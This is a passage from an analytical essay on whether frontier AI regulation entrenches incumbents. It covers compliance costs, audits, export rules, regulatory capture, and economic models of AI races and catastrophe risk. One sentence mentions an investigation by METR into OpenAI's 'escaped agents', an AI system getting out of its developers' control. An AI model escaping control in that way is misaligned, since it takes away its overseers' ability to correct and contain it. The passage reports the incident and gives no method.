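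Penalties create the same problem on a smaller scale. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one earning $10 billion. A fixed maximum is harsher on the smaller company and barely deters the larger one. EU fines for the most capable models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, so the maximum grows with the company.

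### Building on open-weight models

Most companies that use AI adapt models that others have trained rather than train frontier models themselves. Some start from an open-weight model because it is free and they can change it. A law could burden these companies directly, by treating them as developers, or indirectly, by making the original developer less willing to release the weights.

The direct burden depends on how the law counts compute. All three state laws add the compute from the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning. A company that spent $50,000 adapting an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might therefore seem to have made a frontier model. California and New York avoid this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act refer more loosely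 to someone who trains a frontier model using compute that meets the definition, which includes the original run.

A court would probably reject the broader reading, since it would bring thousands of small companies under laws written for a handful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding companies that only host others' models or build applications on them. But a lawyer for an Illinois start-up might not want to test this in court, and legislators could settle the question by copying California's phrase.

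Critics of California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, objected more to its indirect burden. Developers would have had to be able to shut down a covered model completely, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that companies would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off. The bill's author then limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning from being treated as the model's new developer.

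SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks when deciding whether to release a model, though it has no shutdown duty. Assessing and reducing these risks is harder for open weights, because users can remove safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. A careful company might therefore keep its weights private. That would hurt start-ups that depend on such models, even though the law puts no duty on them. But if the model is dangerous, keeping the weights private might be what the law should achieve.

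### Too few auditors

An exemption for small companies doesn't help a medium-sized company that has to hire an auditor but can't find one. Illinois requires a yearly audit starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first passes the revenue threshold, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience employing people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Most people with that expertise work or have worked for AI companies, and former employees often own shares in them.

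An early version of California's SB 53 included an audit requirement, but in 2025 a State Assembly committee delayed it until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to get an annual audit from any competent independent body. Very large developers would also need a government-licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. The requirement to use a licensed verifier would therefore fall on the incumbents. They would all have a year to comply from when the government first licenses a verifier with room for a client, even if that verifier can serve only one of them.

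Newcomers could suffer anyway, because both kinds of reviewer need the same experts. If the largest companies hire most of these experts for permanent reviews, a developer that has just reached the large tier would have 90 days to outbid them for an auditor. The bill would require the GAO to report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence, which suggests that some difficulty is expected.

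A shortage of inspectors threatened the supply of medical devices in the EU. The stricter Medical Device Regulation began to apply in 2021, and manufacturers needed new certificates from approved private inspectors called notified bodies. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU extended its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep devices from disappearing from the market. Perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers would need audits, rather than thousands of manufacturers, so a few good audit firms might be enough. But notified bodies could draw on decades of experience in testing devices, and nobody has yet done a legally required audit of a frontier developer.

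Anthropic's framework would require an independent evaluator within six months. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also wants a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies can't choose the most lenient ones. Assignment would also keep the richest developers from reserving all the best evaluators, as long as the agency running the system gave newcomers fair access.

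### Identity checks for cloud customers

Compute rules can also protect the companies that rent out computing power. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained very capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but never finalized it. The chip export rule of November 2026 brought back a version of this duty for overseas data centres.

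Checking one customer costs about the same for a large provider as for a small one, and the staff, software and legal advice needed for the checks are mostly a fixed cost. A data centre with 760 H100 chips, the amount of compute that the November rule counts as significant, would earn about $13 million a year if it rented out every chip at $2 an hour. One with 100,000 chips would earn about $1.75 billion. If an identity programme cost each of them $1 million a year, it would take 7.5% of the smaller data centre's revenue and 0.06% of the larger one's.

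In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue for a wider system in which providers would also check domestic customers with frontier-scale workloads. They expect only a limited effect on competition, because the system would cover only providers with very large clusters and customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. A provider with 760 chips would be exempt, and a provider large enough to be covered would have only a few such customers to check. This reasoning is convincing for their proposal, but less so for an export rule that reaches much smaller data centres.

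Another problem, which an exemption can't solve, is that the biggest cloud providers are also AI developers or close partners of one. Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are partners of Anthropic. A start-up that rents from them would have to tell a competitor or a competitor's partner who it is and roughly how much compute its training run takes. Heim and colleagues think providers could do most of what the rule requires with billing records and basic technical data they already hold. If so, providers would learn little new, but the rule might require them to keep and study this data.

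### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the clearest example of a compute rule with a built-in advantage for large cloud companies. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, and countries under American arms embargoes could hardly buy any. Every other country, including India, Israel, Singapore and 17 members of the EU, faced a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027.

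A company could avoid the national limits by becoming a "validated end user". The universal version of this status, one of two, let a provider build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment, but only companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allied countries could apply. A provider had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in those countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

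The percentage limits favoured large providers. A provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could place 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the national limit for everybody else. A provider with 20,000 could place 1,400, less than the 1,700 or so that an ordinary customer could order without a licence. Universal status was therefore nearly worthless to a small cloud company but very valuable to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which already had most of their data centres where the rules required them. Applicants also had to meet demanding security standards, and these three companies had long met similar ones as suppliers to the US government.

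The research firm SemiAnalysis titled its analysis of the rule "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears". Oracle was also a large American cloud company, but the 7% limit would have restricted the big expansion it was planning in Malaysia. Its executive vice president Ken Glueck called the rule one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Nvidia also objected, since it would have sold fewer chips.

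The rule helped the hyperscalers less than this suggests. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop the limits on the middle group of countries, arguing that customers there would doubt that American companies could supply them and might turn to China. Foreign companies could also apply for the national version of validated status, which allowed an approved company up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. A state-backed company in the Gulf could probably have qualified, but a start-up in Kenya or Vietnam could hardly have met the conditions.

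On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nobody can measure what the rule would have done to the cloud market. A later government that wants to control where chips go could keep the security conditions and drop the percentages, which favored the largest companies and weren't needed to make them trustworthy.

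### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best-measured evidence on how regulation affects market concentration in technology comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. It applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, and a website can be liable for what its suppliers do with that data.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracks which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services before and after enforcement of the GDPR began. One week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, above all Google and Facebook. Concentration rose by 17% on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of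 the squares of all the suppliers' market shares.

The GDPR's overall effect on concentration among website technology vendors had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, the area regulators examined most closely. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold et al., 2022) followed over 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google lost less business than its smaller competitors and gained market share.

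*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Most of the apps that left had few users, so consumers lost little. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which of them would have become popular.

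These results don't transfer directly to frontier AI. Two people without a lawyer can build an app, but any developer that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also pay for lawyers. The GDPR also has no general exemption for small companies, while the state laws on frontier models do exempt them. If fixed costs fully explained the results, we could learn little from the GDPR about those laws.

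But the website study suggests a different mechanism, which an exemption might not stop. The websites chose the big suppliers themselves, probably because a well-known name seemed safer when the law made the websites partly responsible. A hospital or bank buying AI could reason the same way. If only developers above the revenue line have an audited safety framework, a cautious customer may refuse to buy from anyone else, and the exemption would hurt the companies it was meant to protect. A small developer could pay for an audit voluntarily, but then it would face the fixed cost after all.

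### Compliance next to the cost of training

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of what the frontier laws cost a developer. The closest official figure is the Commerce Department's estimate that the quarterly reports planned under Executive Order 14110 would take all companies together about 5,000 hours a year. Divided among the 15 companies it thought might be covered, that is 333 hours each, or about $67,000 at $200 an hour.

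A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system under the EU's AI Act, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The estimate covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so it is only a rough guide to what a frontier developer would pay.

Regulators mostly have to guess what a rule will cost before anyone has complied with it, and their estimates can be far too low. The US Securities and Exchange Commission expected the new reports on financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley to cost companies an average of $91,000 a year. A 2005 survey of 217 companies put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the surveyed companies were large and the official estimate left out auditors' fees.

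The table compares these figures with the cost of a training run, using the 2024 estimate of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

| Compliance cost | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $1 billion run |
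|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports, $67,000 | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| Quality management system, €193,000 to €330,000 | 0.2–0.4% | 0.02–0.04% |
| First year of Sarbanes-Oxley, $4.36 million | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Hypothetical bill, $10 million | 10% | 1% |

For a company that wants to compete at the frontier, the cost of the training run is a larger barrier than compliance. Even the $10 million compliance bill would rarely decide whether such a company gets started, and the same money would buy very few of the chips it needs to catch up with the leaders. Compliance is a bigger obstacle for a company that trains cheaply but is still covered by a low compute threshold, which is why the EU's lack of a revenue threshold matters more than the details of the American laws.

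Delays could cost developers more than paperwork does. If a $100 million training run takes 90 days, the computing power costs about $33 million a month, and the developer loses money at that rate while its chips are idle. None of the state laws requires a developer to wait for an auditor before releasing a model, but in June 2026 Amodei proposed technical inspections before release, like those for aircraft, and an agency with the power to block a model. A start-up waiting for approval of its first model would have nothing to sell, whereas an incumbent could keep selling its old model and use its chips for something else.

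## When leading companies ask for regulation

If compliance costs protect leading companies from competition, those companies have a reason to ask for regulation, and some have done so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. Amodei wants a law that would slow down every frontier developer in the United States. Critics suspect these requests are mainly a way to keep out competitors, and they call this regulatory capture.

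### What counts as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company can support a rule or profit from it without any capture. A bad rule also doesn't count as capture if it came from legislators misunderstanding the technology, without industry influence.

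The economists Macedoni and Weinberger give an example from tobacco. In 2009 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, with costly rules on testing, reporting and advertising. Philip Morris, which dominated the market, supported the law. Smaller companies such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris may well have profited, but it is hard to say the public lost if the law also saved many smokers' lives.

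The theory of capture goes back to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually want the regulation they get, because it can do things they can't do themselves, such as keeping newcomers out. A few companies with a lot at stake also organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Part of his evidence was that American states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries were a greater threat to the railways.

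Bruce Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that such rules often have sincere supporters. Baptists want shops to stop selling alcohol on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers want the same law because it closes their legal competitors for a day. In Yandle's story these are different people, but an AI company that fears its own technology and also stands to gain from regulation could be both.

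Also in 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a company can gain from a cost it also has to pay. Suppose a rule costs the leading company $1 per customer and its rivals $3, and the market price rises by $2 as a result. If the leader keeps its customers, it earns $1 more from each than before, but it would earn 50 cents less from each if the price rose by only 50 cents.

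### How often companies support stricter rules

In *Lobbying for Regulations* (2024), Macedoni and Weinberger tested this idea on American companies. Their model predicts that large companies will support rules that mainly add fixed costs, because weaker competitors then close and the large companies can take their customers. If a rule adds only a cost per unit, such as a tax on each packet of cigarettes, the model predicts that companies of every size will oppose it.

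The researchers used about 128,000 lobbying reports that companies filed between 1999 and 2020. US law requires these reports to describe the subject of the lobbying but not the company's position, so the researchers had to infer it from the text. Searching for the word "support" would misclassify some reports, because a company that supports a resolution against a pollution rule opposes the rule. The researchers classified 3,086 reports by hand and used them to train a program that classified the rest.

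In the hand-classified reports, companies supported stricter rules 1,434 times and opposed them 387 times, which is 79% support where the position was clear. Another 1,265 reports were unclear. The program's classifications put support at about 97% of clear positions, which is hard to believe for American business as a whole. The program classified nearly three-quarters of the reports as having no clear position, and companies may be more willing to put support in writing than opposition. Klement on Investing's *Companies don’t always oppose regulation*, a newsletter article about the study, puts support at about two-thirds.

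Larger companies supported regulation more often, but in the 2024 version the difference was tiny. A company with ten times the sales of another was about 0.3 percentage points more likely to be in favour. Market share mattered more. A company with an extra ten percentage points of market share was 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to be in favour.

In a new version of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) use over 20,000 reports and again find that larger companies are more supportive of regulation, especially in concentrated industries. In their summary for the website ProMarket, they report that among companies with the same amount of capital, support is 12 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of sales than at the 25th. They also tested whether large companies simply wanted to shape the rules, advertise their quality or look responsible, but none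 of these motives explained the pattern. The finding that larger companies are more supportive looks fairly solid, but the size of the difference evidently depends a lot on which reports and controls are used.

The study's findings support conflicting predictions about frontier AI. The industry is concentrated and most of its compliance costs are fixed, so the biggest developers should favour strict rules. But companies in the study with a lot of physical capital tended to oppose such rules, particularly if they couldn't easily use that capital for something else, and AI developers depend on enormous data centres.

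### What each motive predicts

A company's motive can't be observed directly, but different motives should lead it to support different rules.

| What the company wants | What it should support | What it should oppose |
|---|---|---|
| To keep rivals out | Duties that cost rivals more than they cost it | Exemptions for smaller companies |
| To reduce the danger | Duties that work, including those that cost it the most | Loopholes for dangerous models, its own included |
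| To keep its own costs down | Voluntary or weak rules | Expensive duties, even if they would hurt rivals more |

A company that asks for regulation may oppose a particular bill because it thinks the bill won't work, so opposition doesn't prove that the company is insincere. Supporting a bill is also weak evidence of sincerity if the bill has no chance of passing.

### Altman's licence

In May 2023 Altman proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). This is the kind of regulation Stigler had in mind, since a developer without a licence would have to stay out of the market. Fortune (2024) describes the worry that regulation would benefit a few developers, including OpenAI, and reduce competition.

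However, Altman wanted the scrutiny to fall on "us and our competitors", according to GeekWire, and he spoke separately of a "rich and exciting industry" of start-ups. OpenAI would have needed a licence immediately, while a start-up years behind would have needed one only when it caught up. The proposal would therefore have burdened OpenAI at first and might have protected it later, which is consistent with either motive.

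OpenAI's later behaviour is more informative. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing among other things that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Fortune (2025) described Altman's May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. In it, he urged the United States not to "make a silly mistake".

A company that wanted a licence to keep competitors out should have wanted it more in 2025, when its competitors, including DeepSeek, were stronger. Altman may have dropped the idea because the new administration would never have accepted it. Still, the record as a whole looks more like a company trying to keep its own costs down than one trying to block competitors.

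### Who fought SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a better test because it needed only the governor's signature to become law. It applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm or imminent threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

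OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI bill, and Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that also supported it. OpenAI said the bill could "stifle innovation" (Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024)). A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that his company was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

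This is nearly the opposite of what a simple theory of regulatory capture predicts. The richest companies opposed a bill with many fixed costs, while the companies that supported it, xAI and eventually Anthropic, were newer and smaller. Local News Matters (2024) reports that opponents argued compliance costs could cripple start-ups. If Google and Meta had believed that and wanted protection from start-ups, they should have supported the bill.

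Google and Meta may have had other reasons to care about start-ups, since Google rents computing power to them and Meta wanted them to build on its open-weight models. But the most likely explanation is that these companies expected the bill to cost them more than they would gain from weaker competition. Liability for a disaster isn't a fixed cost, and it could be largest for the company with the most users.

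Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. The Nation reports that the company first offered to support the bill if legislators replaced what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement" with a duty to write safety plans. After the amendments, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he wasn't certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A company that wanted to burden its rivals would probably not have asked for weaker enforcement. But weaker enforcement also reduced the bill's cost to Anthropic, so its support doesn't show how much it was willing to spend on safety.

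Some employees of leading AI companies, including the head of legal at xAI, signed a statement supporting the bill (Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024)). Those at OpenAI, Google or Meta were contradicting their employers, and many of them presumably owned shares. This is some evidence that people in the industry believe the warnings, regardless of what their companies lobby for.

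Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Besides warning about smaller models, he objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California needed safety rules with enforceable penalties. He didn't mention in the letter any danger of protecting incumbents. Extending the bill to small models to address his warning would have placed more of the burden on newcomers.

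### Capture by weak rules

Stigler's theory is about companies that want more regulation, but companies can also capture policy by preventing it. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and invited nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak, or about having none. The channels of influence they mentioned most often were these:

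| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which risks and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies meet officials privately and brief them |
| Academia | 10 | Companies fund researchers and give them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose which facts officials see |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to well-known executives and engineers |
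| Media | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

Much of this works because officials know less than the companies do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts for help, and that these experts often work for the dominant companies. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

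Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. That reason is weaker now, since OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, although its losses also grew. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is consistent with the comparison of compliance and training costs above.

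These interviews show which channels experts worry about, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a law. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest. All three are arguments for less regulation. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't measure how common capture is. Their definition is also broad enough to include disputed readings of copyright and labour law.

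They also report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg formed a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise unlimited money, to promote "industry-friendly policies". Press reports from 2025 suggest that Meta's groups were separate from the one that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman funded, but all the groups wanted lighter rules. The theory of raising rivals' costs would predict opposition to regulation from Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in many start-ups, but not from Brockman or Zuckerberg, whose companies could easily afford to comply.

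*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but it finds the technology industry "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats". It adds that large technology companies have often turned existing regulation to their advantage. If that is right, legislators have more reason to worry that incumbents will learn to use regulation as a barrier to competitors than that they will ask for it.

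### Support for laws that cost little

Anthropic supported SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, while a Silicon Valley business group opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By then, legislators had softened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and letting developers keep risk assessments of their internal models from the public. In 2026 OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, joined Anthropic in supporting state bills.

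According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 creates "a level playing field" by turning the industry's voluntary commitments into law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this because it requires no extra spending from them and forces competitors to match what they already do.

The test fails here because a company that worries about safety will already be taking the precautions such a law requires, so its support looks just like an attempt to raise its rivals' costs. It would also have an honest reason to want the law, since without it careful companies lose ground to careless ones.

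OpenAI has also lobbied on the federal FRONTIER Act, but that alone doesn't show what it wanted. Macedoni and Weinberger had the same problem with most of their reports. OpenAI's views on particular clauses would be better evidence. A company seeking protection should want to drop the bill's extra duties for the very largest developers or extend them to smaller competitors, whereas a sincere one should accept them unless it has a good argument that they don't work.

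### The cartel charge

Amodei's call to pace the frontier led to a more serious accusation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that frontier developers lose money because each has to keep spending heavily to avoid being overtaken, and that they could all spend less if they slowed down together. Amodei also wants a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies can discuss safety. The article argues that this would let them coordinate as a cartel while regulation kept newcomers out.

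It compares the plan to American railways' lobbying for the publication of their rates. Once rates were public, no member of a railway cartel could secretly undercut the others. Inspections of AI laboratories would similarly let each company check that the others were keeping to an agreement.

The first part of the argument is plausible. Companies can also profit from pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but there they profit by avoiding a disaster, so a slowdown that benefits companies isn't necessarily a conspiracy against the public.

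The worry about coordination has a precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three carmakers used permitted technical meetings to hold back an improvement that would have benefited the public. An antitrust exemption for AI companies would be much safer if it covered sharing safety research and warnings, with a regulator present, and excluded prices and product plans.

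The claim about newcomers is weaker. A cartel fails if outsiders can take the customers its members give up, so members must restrain outsiders too. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which could then catch up while the leaders waited. A cartel would be unlikely to include such an exemption, although a start-up that reached the frontier would eventually have to wait too.

The American Conservative's argument is stronger on China. Chinese developers offer cheap open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, and Amodei wants both chip export controls and an agreement with Beijing to slow them down. These measures would restrain the competitors that the exemption leaves free. But someone who sincerely feared a one-sided slowdown would ask for the same measures, so his motive can't be inferred from them.

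The article also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR, one of the organisations that investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. This connection doesn't show that METR favours Anthropic, but inspectors who were lenient towards one company and strict with its rivals could protect that company even under a good law. That is a reason to have a public agency assign inspectors.

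Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. This proposal is better evidence about motive than the paperwork in the state laws, because it would most constrain whichever company has the strongest new model and so the most to gain from using it immediately. Anthropic's own 14-day wait and its delayed training run are some evidence of sincerity, since a company interested only in protection from competitors would gain nothing by slowing down alone, unless it hoped the gesture would help pass a law. Anthropic would provide stronger evidence by accepting the full 60 to 90 days, under inspection, while it was clearly ahead.

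## Whether fewer developers means less danger

Critics complain that compute rules make developers race harder and keep new companies out. These complaints partly conflict, because if extra competitors make a race more dangerous, a rule that keeps them out should reduce the danger.

### Why extra developers could add risk

If each developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40% with ten developers and 10% with two. The true difference is probably smaller, because developers use similar methods and may all make the same mistake. But developers differ in how careful they are, so a larger group is more likely to include a reckless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people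 at most intellectual work. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 probably couldn't afford a frontier training run today.

Competition can also make every developer less careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

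This critical size also matters for compute rules. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can help when there are few firms, because they then have room to spend more on safety as well as speed. A compute cap might therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two or three firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to what critics of entrenchment fear.

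Even two firms can race recklessly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch an AI system now or test it first. The first to launch gets a larger share of the market, so both may launch early even if their combined profits would be higher if they waited. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because a firm with a safe product can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and so gains more from launching first. A licensing rule that leaves two companies using the same methods could therefore be worse than one that leaves two with different methods. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that developers will stop racing only if they bear the cost of ruin themselves.

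### Removing a competitor or limiting everyone's speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan quantifies the effect of an extra competitor. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A disaster at any laboratory ruins them all. Safety knowledge grows with time, so going slower usually reduces the danger.

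A laboratory accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The formula multiplies r by N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is the gain from beating rivals. It depends on how much a head start improves the odds of winning (κ) and on the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner (π, one half when there are three laboratories). In the main example, a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

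For three laboratories, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, and nearly all of it comes from competition between them. If a common rule made them all move at the same pace, none could win by hurrying, and the hurdle would fall to 0.25%.

| | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
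| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Going from three laboratories to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, while the common rule removes 69 and leaves all three in business. Even a common rule that may delay progress by only a year reduces risk more than removing a competitor does. A government that wants a less dangerous race would therefore do better to limit every company's speed than to keep companies out.

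The figures deserve little trust. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability, then sets κ to produce that split. If the risk starts at 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. The modelled laboratories also make their choices without regard to customer revenue, although real companies depend on it.

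The effect of the number of laboratories also depends on assuming that the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many there are. Gan also tries a version in which the danger from each laboratory is fixed instead. With ten laboratories, that version's formula gives a hurdle of 5.4%, compared with 7.5% for two, so each of the ten would go slower. But the total risk would still be over 90%, compared with at most about 60% for two, because a disaster could start in five times as many places.

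Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not mention speed, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. If it led every laboratory to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, in the model they would use the other 75% for capability, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same increase in safety compute would reduce the risk to 4%. The model probably exaggerates how much the capability work would offset the safety work, since it leaves no compute for customers.

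The race also slows in the model if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule without any leaving the market. Gan admits that real laboratories would publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### The danger of concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, also prefers openness to licensing. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance would leave the most powerful models to groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. He warns that such groups could become more powerful than any state, and points out that large differences in power have often led to violence. Gan's result on publication gives his case some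 unexpected support. But the danger in Gan's model is losing control of an AI, and the model leaves out people who would use a published method to do harm.

Dependence on a few companies would be a problem even if all of them meant well. A hospital or bank that relies on one of two suppliers has little choice if the supplier raises its prices or withdraws a product. If both suppliers' products share a flaw, it affects nearly all their customers. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, whom Sastry and colleagues cite, has long argued that digital technology drove economic growth partly because people could use it without permission. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the digital economy made up about a tenth of American GDP. A licence for frontier training would not directly affect most of that activity, but it would give officials some control over a resource that more and more of the economy needs.

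Sastry and colleagues say that control over computing power is fairly widely spread at present, and warn that governments that centralised power in the past have suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and made poor economic decisions. Some safeguards also concentrate power. One that they discuss would require several parties to approve a dangerous training run. This would stop any one of them from acting alone, but it would also let each of them block a new technology.

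The cost of frontier models may concentrate power even without regulation, and *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that this could be the "default path". A licensing requirement adds little to that concentration if it only excludes companies that couldn't have afforded to develop a frontier model anyway.

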